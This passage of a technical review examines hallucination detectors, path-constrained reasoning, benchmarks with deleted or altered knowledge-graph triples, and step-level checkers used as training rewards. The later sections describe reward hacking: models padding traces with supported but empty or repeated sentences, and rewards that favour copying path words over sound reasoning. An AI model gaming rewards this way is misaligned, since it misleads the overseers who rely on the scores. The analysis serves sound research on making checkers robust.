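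The researchers didn't compare LUCID with sending questions to the large model at random. At 35% of the cost, random selection would probably have closed about 35% of the gap between the two models, reaching 72.0%, while LUCID closed 91% of it. Across the nine settings, LUCID closed between 82% and 100% of the gap for 35% to 52% of the cost. So it is good at predicting which questions the small model will get wrong, although this doesn't show that it can detect an unsupported step behind a right answer.

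LUCID works only if the user can read the model's attention scores, which providers of closed models don't expose. Zhu and colleagues report a running time of 0.04 milliseconds per response, but this almost certainly doesn't include collecting the attention scores. They left out some examples because collecting the scores ran out of memory, and others because the retrieved graph was too large.

### How KG-Guard classifies answers

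KG-Guard needs no access to the language model's internals. It takes the question, the retrieved graph and the entities the model proposed as answers, and classifies each proposed answer as right or wrong. A text encoder turns the name of every entity and relation into an embedding. KG-Guard then adds two marks to each entity, one for whether the question mentions it and one for whether the model proposed it as an answer. It also adds a node for the question and links it to the entities the question mentions.

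A two-layer graph neural network processes this graph. A small classifier then takes the network's vector for a proposed answer and the question's embedding, and returns the probability that the answer is wrong.

Information travels one link per layer, so a node's vector may not reflect all of a long path. In the Norvik Labs graph, Finland is three links from the company. After two layers, the vector for Finland can reflect that Turku is in Finland and that Reyes was born in Turku, but not that Reyes founded Norvik Labs. The classifier also receives the question, so it might learn that a country of birth is the right kind of answer, but it would have little way to check that the path starts with the right person.

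*KG-Guard* defines a hallucination as an answer that is missing from the answer key. This definition doesn't depend on the triples, so an answer the model remembered from training counts as right if the key contains it, and an answer the triples fully support counts as a hallucination if the key omits it. Zhang and colleagues judged only about half of a sample of CWQ answers to be correct, so some of KG-Guard's training labels must be wrong.

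Many of the labelled hallucinations also begin with failed retrieval. The retrieved graph contained a correct answer for 63.0% of the test questions in WebQSP, 39.9% in CWQ and 47.7% in PUGG, a set of Polish questions over Wikidata. The model could only choose entities in the graph or reply "unknown", so any entity it chose was wrong when the graph lacked a correct answer. It replied "unknown" to 39–55% of those questions. When a correct answer was present, around 40% of the entities it chose were wrong.

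### KG-Guard's scores

The next table gives results for answers by Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model from 2025. The second number in each cell is the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. For a detector that guesses at random, this number equals the percentage of answers that are wrong.

| Detector | WebQSP, F1 / area | CWQ, F1 / area | PUGG, F1 / area |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 / 91.4 | 87.4 / 94.2 | 84.3 / 90.0 |
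| RoBERTa, a text classifier trained on the same labels | 63.7 / 70.2 | 87.7 / 95.5 | 76.7 / 86.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 61.2 / 52.8 | 84.0 / 79.8 | 85.5 / 83.1 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 / 65.5 | 84.2 / 88.4 | 81.2 / 88.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout as judge | 41.0 / 57.5 | 61.2 / 82.0 | 60.8 / 82.7 |
| Flag every answer | 65.9 / 49.1 | 83.5 / 71.7 | 83.5 / 71.6 |

About 72% of the answers on CWQ and PUGG were wrong, so flagging every answer gives an F1 of 83.5, and a high F1 on these datasets is little evidence that a detector works. The areas under the curve show that KG-Guard distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on all three datasets. Its advantage is clearest on WebQSP, where about half of the answers were wrong. Removing the graph network and leaving only the question's text lowered its F1 by 11.4 points on WebQSP, compared with 4.6 on CWQ and 2.0 on PUGG.

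On WebQSP, GPT-5-mini was right 85% of the time when it flagged an answer, but it flagged only 45% of the wrong answers. Some of the answers it missed may count as wrong only because the answer key omits them, even though the triples support them. KG-Guard could learn patterns in this kind of key because it was trained on thousands of labels based on one, while GPT-5-mini had only a prompt.

The ranking also depends on which system produced the answers. The researchers repeated the test with G-Retriever, which uses a language model fine-tuned to pick answers from the same graphs. GPT-5-mini scored 85.9 on WebQSP, 88.4 on CWQ and 90.5 on PUGG, ahead of KG-Guard's 77.4, 86.4 and 86.9. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but G-Retriever's mistakes may have been easier to spot from the triples.

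KG-Guard learns the typical mistakes of one system, so it has to be retrained for every new combination of model and retriever, as it was for G-Retriever. When the researchers instead trained the same network to recognize correct answers in general, with the same number of examples, its F1 fell from 87.4 to 81.7 on CWQ and from 84.3 to 71.3 on PUGG. A user who changes the answering model may therefore need new labels.

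KG-Guard's main attraction is that it needs little memory and computation. It has 358 million parameters, including its English text encoder, and takes up about 0.7 GB, while Llama-4-Scout has 109 billion and takes up about 218 GB. Only 2.5 million of KG-Guard's parameters need training. It makes no calls to a language model, whereas SelfCheckGPT needs ten for each question.

### Using the flags to correct answers

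The researchers also used KG-Guard's flags to improve answers. They told Llama-4-Scout which of its answers KG-Guard had flagged and asked it to try again, up to five times. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQSP, from 51.1% to 68.8% on CWQ and from 45.3% to 62.3% on PUGG. Most of the gain came from the first retry.

Retries use the same graph, which contains a correct answer for only 39.9% of CWQ questions, so the model can't have found the right answers to 68.8% of them. The evaluation must have left out many questions whose answers the retriever had missed, or counted "unknown" as correct for them. Either way, the share of all test questions that the model answers correctly would be lower than these percentages.

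The experiment also lacks a control in which the model simply tries again. A second attempt might help by itself. A flag also removes one wrong option, and on WebQSP and CWQ the graph typically contains only about 16 entities. Flagging answers at random would show how much of the gain depends on KG-Guard being right.

### Locating the faulty step

Neither detector can identify which step of a trace is wrong. KG-Guard doesn't read the trace. In the Norvik Labs example, the answer "Finland" is correct, so KG-Guard should pass it despite the trace's unsupported claim about Helsinki and its claims about the headquarters and Jon Berg. The researchers tried adding a summary of the model's reasoning and marking the triples it cited, but neither helped consistently. The trace may add little information beyond the graph for predicting whether an answer matches the key.

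LUCID's labels cover the whole response, so the claim that Norvik Labs is based in Turku would make the trace count as a hallucination. But LUCID would return one probability for all five claims, so a reader would still have to check each one. A system like SAFE couldn't use that probability to tell the model which step to rewrite.

A detector could in principle use attention to judge each step separately. LUCID's program has a separate set of attention scores for every token before averaging them, so it could average them within each step instead. Training such a detector would require traces over knowledge graphs with a human label on every step, but Zhu and colleagues labelled only whole responses.

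*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) describes a detector for prose that keeps some of this detail by linking fragments of a response to one another and to the fragments of context that influenced them. Finding the links is slow because it requires a separate calculation through the whole model for each generated token. The detector then flattens the links into a sequence for a small classifier, losing information about how an error spreads from one fragment to the next.

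## When the retrieved triples are incomplete or false: BRINK and altered graphs

The Norvik Labs answer depends on the triple (Turku, located_in, Finland). If the retriever drops it, "Reyes was born in Finland" is still true but becomes unsupported. If someone instead changes the triple to (Turku, located_in, Sweden), the triples support "Reyes was born in Sweden" and contradict the true claim, assuming a person has only one country of birth. A checker that compares claims with triples will reject the true claim in both cases, and in the second it will also accept the false claim about Sweden.

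Several studies have deleted or altered triples to see how question-answering systems respond. Two of the systems tested, Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) and Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR), are designed to prevent unsupported steps by basing the model's reasoning on paths in the graph, so they depend heavily on what the graph contains.

### Tying a model to existing paths

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates planning from retrieval. As in the later KG-TRACES, a fine-tuned model writes sequences of relations as a plan, a program collects the matching paths, and the model reads them and answers. The plan contains no entity names, so it still works when the facts change. If the graph listed a new founder for Norvik Labs, the same plan would lead to that person's country of birth.

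RoG's retrieved paths are real, but nothing controls what the model writes after reading them. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, cite an analysis that put RoG's hallucination errors at 33%. They designed GCR to prevent invented paths:

1. A program collects every path up to a set length from the entities in the question and writes each one as a string, such as "Norvik Labs -> founded_by -> Ana Reyes".
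2. It splits the strings into tokens and stores them in a trie, a tree in which strings that begin the same way share a branch.
3. A small fine-tuned model writes a path one token at a time. The program multiplies the probability of each possible next token by 1 if the result would still be the beginning of a stored path, and by 0 otherwise.
4. Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a candidate answer.
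5. A larger general-purpose model reads several paths and candidate answers, then writes the final answer.

After "Norvik Labs -> founded_by ->", the model can write only "Ana Reyes", even if it would otherwise have chosen "Jon Berg".

Luo and colleagues describe the result as zero hallucination, meaning that every generated path exists in the graph. They justify this by assuming that the facts in knowledge graphs are usually verified. If the graph places Turku in Sweden, GCR can produce a false path that still meets this definition. GCR can't produce the right path if the triple about Turku is missing or the length limit is too low. Finland is three links from Norvik Labs, so a limit of two would exclude it.

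An existing path may also be irrelevant, as when a CCoR query follows the wrong relation, or it may not be enough to prove the conclusion. In one example, Alice is married to Bob, and Bob is Charlie's father. Luo and colleagues infer that Alice is Charlie's mother, but she could be his stepmother. The restriction also doesn't apply to the candidate answer or the final answer, so either can contain a claim that no path supports.

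### How BRINK hides an answer

Deleting triples at random may leave some questions with no answer, as deleting Turku's country does. One can't judge a model's reasoning by a wrong answer to such a question. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRINK, a benchmark in which triples are deleted only if they can be inferred from others that remain. For example, a graph might no longer state that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother but still show that they have the same father. Reyes's country of birth already has to be inferred in this way, from two of the original Norvik triples.

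To find such cases, the researchers used AMIE3, a program that proposes rules and counts how often they hold in a graph. Suppose it proposes that companies have their headquarters where their founders were born:

(x, founded_by, y) and (y, born_in, z) → (x, headquartered_in, z)

If the graph gives the founder's birthplace for 100 companies, and 40 of them have their headquarters there, the rule's confidence is 40%. This counts companies with no recorded headquarters as failures of the rule, so AMIE3 also calculates an adjusted confidence that leaves them out. If there are 20 such companies, the adjusted confidence is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Head coverage is the share of all headquarters triples that the rule reproduces. If the graph has 300, it is about 13%. BRINK requires at least 30% confidence, 40% adjusted confidence and 10% head coverage, so this rule would qualify.

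For each rule, Zhou and colleagues took up to 30 cases in which the graph contained both the conditions and the conclusion. They deleted each conclusion, kept the conditions, and checked that no deletion removed a triple that another case needed. GPT-4 then turned each deleted triple into a question.

| Graph | Triples deleted | Rules | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, a synthetic graph of relatives | 1,830 of 17,615 | 145 | 2,165 |
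| FB15k-237, a part of Freebase | 5,904 of 204,087 | 1,066 | 5,449 |
| Wikidata5m, a part of Wikidata | 32,101 of 20,510,107 | 235 | 34,651 |

A derived answer can count as supported without a triple of its own, but only if it follows from an accepted rule. The joining rule for birthplaces has few exceptions, if any, but many of BRINK's rules only describe what is usually true. In one example, a system has to infer that two men are brothers because one is a child's father and the other is the child's uncle, although the uncle could be the mother's brother. In another, it has to infer that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film is American, New York is in the United States and New York's GDP is in dollars.

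BRINK's expected answers match the original graph because each deleted triple came from it. But the same rules can give wrong answers elsewhere. For example, the headquarters rule would place Norvik Labs in Turku, although it is in Oslo. If a company can have only one headquarters, the Norvik triples contradict the rule unless it allows exceptions. A strict checker could therefore reasonably label some of BRINK's correct answers "unsupported", because the remaining triples make them likely but don't prove them.

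### What the systems lost

Zhou and colleagues tested six systems. They trained RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever on BRINK's questions, and ran Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and StructGPT with GPT-3.5 and no extra training. In the main experiments, they replaced entity names with random numbers so that the models couldn't recall facts about the entities.

A question can have several right answers, and the graph may still state some of them directly. The researchers therefore measured how often a system that found at least one right answer also found the answer whose triple they had deleted. This share fell sharply for all six systems on all three graphs.

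The clearest figures are for a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph, which asks the language model to supply missing triples. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Graph | Found any right answer | Of these, also found the hidden answer | Found the hidden answer, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60% | 96% | 58% |
| Family, triples deleted | 58% | 28% | 16% |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46% | 57% | 26% |
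| FB15k-237, triples deleted | 20% | 23% | 5% |

On the Family graph, the system's ordinary score fell by only two points, although it found far fewer of the hidden answers. Other systems' ordinary scores fell further. Under a looser test that accepts any response containing a correct answer, RoG's score dropped from 69.5% to 63.0% and Plan-on-Graph's from 57.6% to 45.3%.

RoG and GNN-RAG lost less than the untrained systems, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs taught them to use indirect paths. But the researchers split the questions randomly into training and test sets, and the Family graph has about 15 questions per rule, so the trained systems had probably practised most of the rules in the test. The untrained systems had to guess which imperfect rules the benchmark expected them to use. Reserving some rules for the test would show whether training teaches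 inference in general or only these particular rules.

About 70% of the failures occurred because the system retrieved no path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved a supporting path but still answered incorrectly. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the path and the rule, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the answers and GPT-3.5 found 84% to 88%. This shows that the questions are answerable, but it doesn't show whether the models would have thought of the rules themselves.

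Some of the failures had little to do with inference. One system, asked who the actor Ian Holm's spouse was, retrieved the triple (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton) but answered "Marriage". The experimenters had deleted only the reverse triple, so the retrieved triple still contained the answer.

To study the role of memory, the researchers restored the names in FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m. F1 rose substantially, whereas official Freebase identifiers worked no better than random numbers. They conclude that the models rely heavily on memorized facts, but they didn't count how many answers came from memory. Names can also help in other ways. For example, "New York" indicates a place, which a number doesn't, and this makes it easier for a model to choose a path. A test with realistic but invented names would separate these effects. The closest available figure for answers from memory is still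 Sun and colleagues' 20% for Think-on-Graph, which comes from different questions and an intact graph.

### Random errors in DBpedia

BRINK removes true triples but adds no false ones. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, tested both kinds of damage. Their benchmark, OKGQA, has 850 open-ended questions that call for a paragraph, such as why Nixon resigned, along with relevant parts of DBpedia. In a variant called OKGQA-P, they altered a chosen share of the triples in one of four ways:

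- swapping the relations of two triples
- replacing a relation with a similar but wrong one
- replacing the object of a triple with another entity
- deleting a triple

They scored the responses with FActScore, which splits a response into claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Triples from the original graph raised GPT-4o's score from 55.3% to between 72.5% and 75.6%, depending on the retrieval method. The benefit shrank as the share of altered triples grew. When the model received separate triples or paths, the benefit had disappeared by the time about half the triples were altered, and the scores fell below those of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Scores fell less when the model received connected subgraphs.

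Sui and colleagues argue that retrieval should still help in practice because a graph like Wikidata is unlikely to have so many errors. That may be true on average, but a single false triple is enough to make an answer wrong if the answer depends on it.

FActScore also measures whether a claim is true, not whether the retrieved triples support it. If the altered graph places Turku in Sweden, a model that copies this loses credit, while one that writes "Finland" from memory gains it. The scores therefore can't show whether a model did well because it ignored the false triples or because the remaining true ones were useful.

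### Changing the answers in WebQSP

In *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a master's thesis from Politecnico di Milano (2025–2026), Dell'Oro altered the triples that matter most to each of 1,462 WebQSP questions by renaming the correct answers throughout that question's graph. For Norvik Labs, this would mean changing "Finland" to "Sweden" wherever it appeared.

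There were four altered versions. In the slight, significant and comical versions, a language model wrote the replacement names for most answers. The fourth used meaningless eight-character codes. A response counts as adherent if it matches the altered graph, resistant if it matches the original answer, and incorrect if it matches neither. For Norvik Labs, "Sweden" would be adherent, "Finland" resistant and "Norway" incorrect.

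The table gives results with GPT-4.1-nano writing the final answer. Any correct answer on the original graph counts as adherent.

| Version of the graph | GCR: adherent / resistant / incorrect | RoG: adherent / resistant / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% / 0% / 13% | 80% / 0% / 20% |
| Slight | 64% / 10% / 26% | 50% / 21% / 30% |
| Significant | 52% / 11% / 37% | 39% / 20% / 41% |
| Comical | 63% / 10% / 27% | 42% / 25% / 33% |
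| Codes | 24% / 21% / 55% | 7% / 35% / 58% |

All of GCR's paths existed in the graph, whereas 16% of RoG's plans matched no path. But a path's existence doesn't guarantee that the final answer follows it. When the graph was significantly altered, GCR's final answer followed the altered graph only 52% of the time, and only 59% of the time even on questions where GCR had found a correct path to the altered answer.

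Memory explains only part of this. Most of GCR's non-adherent answers matched neither the altered answer nor the original one. Some may still have come from memory, because the answer key is incomplete. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that the models gave without a graph and that were marked wrong, and attributed 44 to faults in the key. But on the significantly altered graph, when a correct path was available, GCR's adherence was almost the same whether GPT-4.1-nano had known the original answer (59%) or not (58%). If memory were the main obstacle, adherence should have been clearly lower when the model knew the answer. Irrelevant paths in the prompt may have caused some of the errors.

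The version with codes is harder to interpret because a model could reasonably mistake a string of random characters for an internal identifier, like those of Freebase's unnamed nodes, and look for a better answer.

GPT-4.1 did little better than GPT-4.1-nano in most settings, but Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions, so the margins of error are about ten points either way. The third system, Think-on-Graph, failed to produce any path in 77% of the experiments with GPT-4.1-nano and 50% of those with GPT-4.1. Sun and colleagues had reported much better results for it, so the failures may come from Dell'Oro's set-up. Think-on-Graph's adherence of 1% to 7% is therefore weak evidence about how the method handles false triples.

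### Strict and lenient checking

Suppose an altered graph places Turku in Sweden and a model answers "Finland". OKGQA's scoring rewards the answer, while Dell'Oro's counts it as non-adherent. The same disagreement arises over how to check reasoning steps. A strict checker uses only the retrieved triples and the accepted rules. A lenient checker also accepts claims it can confirm from its own memory or another source, and rejects claims that either one contradicts.

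| Triple about Turku | Claim | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Reyes was born in Finland | unsupported | accepts |
| Changed to Sweden | Reyes was born in Finland | contradicted | accepts |
| Changed to Sweden | Reyes was born in Sweden | supported | rejects |

The lenient verdicts assume that the checker knows where Turku is.

The main argument for strict checking is that the model can't distinguish a false triple from an updated one. Suppose a company's graph names a new chief executive, but the model learned only about the previous one. If the model trusts its memory over the graph, as it did correctly with Turku, it will be wrong. People often use a graph because it holds private or recent facts that the model never learned. A strict verdict also lets a reader trace each claim to a triple. A lenient checker may pass a claim because its memory matches the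 model's, including the mistakes.

One argument for lenient checking is that most users want true answers, and a strict score can reward a model for repeating errors in the graph. The outdated stadium name in Sun and colleagues' example would pass a strict check. These errors are a particular concern in graphs that programs extract from text, such as the company filings that Kumar and colleagues studied. Strict checking also penalizes harmless common knowledge. If the retriever omits Turku's country, most readers would not object to a model supplying it.

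Both arguments are sound, but the strict verdict measures support, while the lenient one tries to measure truth. Combining them in one score hides the most useful cases, where the two verdicts differ. A checker that reported both could mark "Reyes was born in Finland" as contradicted by the triples but confirmed by an encyclopedia, which would also alert the graph's maintainers to a likely error. The truth check should use a source that people can inspect, because a checker's memory is no easier to verify than the model's.

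The model's answer can make the conflict explicit, for example by stating that the graph places Turku in Sweden but that the city appears to be in Finland. A checker could then confirm the first statement from the triples and label the second as a correction from the model's memory. If the answer silently replaces Sweden with Finland, the reader has no warning that it departs from the graph.

### Keeping unsupported claims without endorsing them

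Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, keep a strict definition of support but argue that a system shouldn't automatically discard a claim that lacks it. Besides supported, contradicted and unsupported, they add a fourth status, "out of schema", for claims the graph has no way to express. If a graph had no relation for education, for example, the claim that Reyes studied in Helsinki would be out of schema.

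Their central result is a proof that a strict rule can't separate all true unsupported claims from all false ones. Two possible worlds can produce the same retrieved triples, none of which gives Turku's country, even though Turku is in Finland in the first world and not in the second. A rule that uses only the retrieved triples must treat "Reyes was born in Finland" the same way in both, so accepting the claim is wrong in the second world and rejecting it is wrong in the first. Memory or another source can help by adding information, which a better search of the same triples can't do, but the problem remains for any fact that those sources also lack.

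Rejecting everything unsupported can discard correct reasoning paths even when retrieval is good. The path from Norvik Labs to Finland needs three triples. If the retriever finds each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73% of the time. A system that requires a complete path would reject the correct one in the other 27% of cases.

Li and Song instead lower the probability of a reasoning path according to how badly it fits the evidence:

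new probability = old probability × e^(−λE) / Z

E is the penalty for a poor fit, λ sets how much weight the graph gets, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An unsupported path gets a finite penalty, so it becomes less likely but stays possible. Rejecting it outright would require an infinite penalty.

Suppose a model initially gives Finland a probability of 0.9 and Sweden 0.1. If the triple about Turku is missing, both answers get the same penalty, so their probabilities don't change. If the triple places Turku in Sweden, Finland gets the larger penalty. Sweden becomes the more likely answer once λ times the difference between the penalties exceeds ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If this product is 3, Finland's probability falls to 31%. Greater trust in the graph therefore makes the system better at correcting false memories but also more likely to adopt false triples.

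The proposal handles missing triples better than false ones. Li and Song allow a system to trust some triples less than others, based on their source or age, but a false triple from a reliable source would still mislead it. Their formula for missing support caps the penalty, so contradicted claims would need a higher cap than unsupported ones to receive the larger penalty that the theory requires. The paper contains no experiments, and each system's designers would have to choose the penalties and λ.

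Under the theory, strict rejection is justified when the evidence is complete for the relevant entities, relations and period (the locally closed reading). Otherwise, Li and Song recommend that the system search again, seek verification, decline to answer, or give the answer labeled as unverified by the graph. If Turku's country is missing, for example, a system could still answer "Finland" and state that the last link came from memory.

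## Using a step checker as a training reward

Training keeps changing the traces a step checker must judge, unlike a benchmark, which has a fixed set. If a language model is rewarded for every step the checker accepts, training makes such steps more common, including those the checker accepts by mistake. A flaw in the checker that affects few traces at first can therefore affect most of them later, a problem known as reward hacking. Researchers take this risk because the alternative, rewarding only the final answer, also reinforces any unsupported steps that came before a right answer.

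### How a reward reaches a step

The usual training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several responses to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward and calculates its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the Norvik Labs question four times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right response has an advantage of 1. Every token in a right response gets that advantage, so training reinforces "She studied in Helsinki" as strongly as "Reyes founded the company".

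A step reward gives sentences in the same response different advantages. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses HHEM-2.1, a version of an entailment model from the GraphEval tests, to compare each sentence with the evidence. Sentences that contradict the evidence get a negative advantage even if the response as a whole has a positive one, and sentences that the evidence entails get a positive advantage even if the response has a negative one. The model can therefore learn from a good step that preceded a wrong answer.

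Neutral sentences keep the advantage of the whole response. This makes sense for remarks such as "Wait, let me check". But the claim about Helsinki is also neutral, so training would still reinforce it whenever the answer was right.

### Supported sentences that add nothing

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, also used HHEM-2.1, but with only two verdicts, faithful and unfaithful. They trained three small reasoning models on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with passages as evidence. Each token in the trace gets the reward of its sentence:

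| Final answer | Sentence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | any | −1 |
| right | unfaithful | −1 |
| right | faithful | 1 − repeat penalty − loop penalty |

The penalties exist because the models learned to write sentences that were supported but added nothing. In one training trace, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed the first film and Henri Colpi the second, and that this "aligns with" the information provided, but it never compared their dates of birth.

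To calculate the repeat penalty, a program finds the earlier sentence whose embedding is most similar to that of the new one. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence counts as a repeat:

repeat penalty = 0.2 × number of repeats of that earlier sentence so far

Before any loop penalty, the first repeat therefore receives 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and later ones 0. The loop penalty applies to the whole trace and grows with the share of word sequences that occur more than once.

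Under this formula, a model can earn rewards for empty steps in at least two ways. If each paraphrase is closest to the one just before it, every paraphrase counts as a first repeat and earns 0.8. The model could also restate each item of evidence once. For example, "Norvik Labs is headquartered in Oslo" would earn the full reward, although it doesn't help find the founder's country of birth.

Training also depends on how a reward compares with the average, because the program subtracts from it the mean token reward across all responses to the question. If the mean is 0.5, even a second repeat, with a reward of 0.6, becomes more likely.

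Nie and colleagues combined these rewards with resampling. When HHEM-2.1 flags a sentence, the program cuts the trace just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two traces that are identical up to that point.

The next table gives results averaged over five question sets. The first number in each cell is the percentage of final answers that the context supports, according to Qwen3-32B, and the second is the F1 of the answers.

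| Model | Before training | Reward for answers only | Step rewards and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

Resampling accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful 67.2% of the time, barely more than before training, although F1 still rose to 54.3. Removing the repeat penalty lowered faithfulness by only 1.9 points and F1 by 1.2, and results typically varied by about a point between runs.

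The table covers only final answers, but Nie and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B judge every sentence of the traces on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. In traces with right answers, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Extra supported sentences would lower these percentages even if the number of errors stayed the same, but such padding can't explain the whole improvement. Among the sentences that mattered most to the answer, the share of unsupported sentences also fell, from 19.3% to 5.0% for the DeepSeek model. The researchers identified these important sentences by removing sentences one at a time and measuring how much less predictable the answer became. With the step checker in the reward, Qwen3-1.7B also generated only 231 tokens per sample during training, compared with 1,805 when only answers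 were rewarded.

The choice of checker made a large difference. When Qwen3-8B replaced HHEM-2.1 as the checker, training lowered the share of faithful answers for both Qwen models, to 76.1% for the 0.6B model and 83.4% for the 1.7B model. This fits GRACE's finding that Qwen3-8B was a poor judge of steps without fine-tuning.

HHEM-2.1 itself makes mistakes. On 200 responses by the DeepSeek model that people had labelled sentence by sentence, it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. The responses apparently came from the model before training, so these figures don't measure how well HHEM-2.1 judged the kinds of sentence that training encouraged.

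Nie and colleagues also tested whether unfaithful steps do any harm when the answer is right. GPT-5.2 read such steps from NewsQA traces and wrote new questions designed to trigger the same mistakes. The untrained DeepSeek model answered 40.5% of these questions faithfully. Training on answers alone raised this to 52.9%, and the full method raised it to 65.5%.

This doesn't prove that the unfaithful steps caused the wrong answers, because the researchers also told GPT-5.2 to add other distractions and kept only the question that produced the most errors out of every five. Equally difficult questions based on faithful steps would have been a useful control.

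### GRACE's training experiment

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on the four question sets from which they had built GRACE. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judged the steps, and each response received this reward:

reward = answer F1 + share of steps judged faithful − 1 if the format is wrong

Another version left out the share of faithful steps. Faithfulness in the table is the average share of steps in a trace that Qwen3.5-27B judged faithful.

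| Model | Reward | Answer F1, exam questions | Answer F1, multi-hop | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | no training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | answers only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | answers and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | no training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | answers only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | answers and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 |

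Rewarding answers alone made the smaller model more accurate but less faithful. Adding the step reward made it more faithful than before training and slightly more accurate still. The larger model's faithfulness barely changed, and the one-point gain from the step reward could be noise. One possible reason is that the larger model made fewer errors to begin with. The checker also had only 4 billion parameters, so it may have missed many of the errors that remained.

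This reward doesn't penalize empty steps, so a model can raise its share of faithful steps by adding them, without correcting anything. In the Norvik Labs trace, two of the five claims are supported, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.4 if each claim is a step. Restating the five triples would add five faithful steps and raise the score to 0.7, with all three unsupported claims still in the trace. The evaluation uses the same kind of average, so padding would raise that score too. The published results don't show whether the traces grew longer.

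*SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of good steps making up for bad ones by multiplying the probabilities that each step is sound instead of averaging them. Three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.7, but their product is 0.07. Multiplying also penalizes long paths, since ten steps at 0.95 give a product of 0.60. *SCPRM* therefore adds a second score for how closely the path so far matches what the question asks for. It uses these scores to guide a search through a graph rather than to train the model that reasons.

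### Rewarding the words on a path

A knowledge graph can also supply a reward without a trained checker. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) generated multiple-choice medical questions from paths in UMLS, the collection of medical vocabularies that FAITH also uses, so each training question came with the path that produced it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 19,660 worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more questions.

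The program collects the words in the names of the path's entities and measures what share of them appear anywhere in the trace:

coverage = path words in the trace / all path words

path reward = (1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two path words appear) × repetition factor

A right answer adds only 0.1 to the reward, while a wrong one subtracts 1. In the Norvik Labs example, the path runs from Norvik Labs through Ana Reyes and Turku to Finland, so it has six path words: Norvik, Labs, Ana, Reyes, Turku and Finland. The rewards below assume no reduction for repetition.

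| Trace | Answer | Path words | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reyes founded Norvik Labs. She was born in Turku, which is in Finland." | Finland | 5 of 6 | 1.4 |
| "Ana Reyes sued Norvik Labs in Turku, Finland." | Finland | 6 of 6 | 1.6 |
| "Ana Reyes sued Norvik Labs in Turku, Finland." | Norway | 6 of 6 | 0.5 |
| A trace with none of the path words | Finland | 0 of 6 | 0.1 |

The claim about suing gets a higher reward than the correct reasoning only because it includes the founder's first name. Even with the wrong answer, it gets a higher reward than a right answer whose trace names nothing on the path. Nguyen and colleagues' matching formula had a milder version of this weakness, since it gave the relation little weight, while this reward gives it none.

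The repetition factor lowers the reward for traces that repeat themselves, which discourages the model from looping. Repetition can't raise coverage, because each path word counts only once. The factor doesn't penalize a false sentence that the model writes only once.

The paper describes the reward in two different ways. The formula in the main text uses only entity words, but the pseudocode in the appendix extracts triples from the trace and compares them with the path, which could catch the claim about suing.

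Two later papers, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) and *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), give the path reward only when the answer is right. This condition would remove the reward in the third row of the table but not in the second.

*Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to questions over Freebase and Wikidata. A triple counts only if its subject, relation and object all appear in the trace, so the claim about suing would fail. But they can appear in any order, so "Jon Berg advised Ana Reyes" would still match the triple in which Reyes advised Berg. "Reyes founded Norvik Labs" would fail because it contains neither "founded_by" nor the full name "Ana Reyes". The reward therefore encourages a model to copy the graph's labels, whether or not it uses them correctly.

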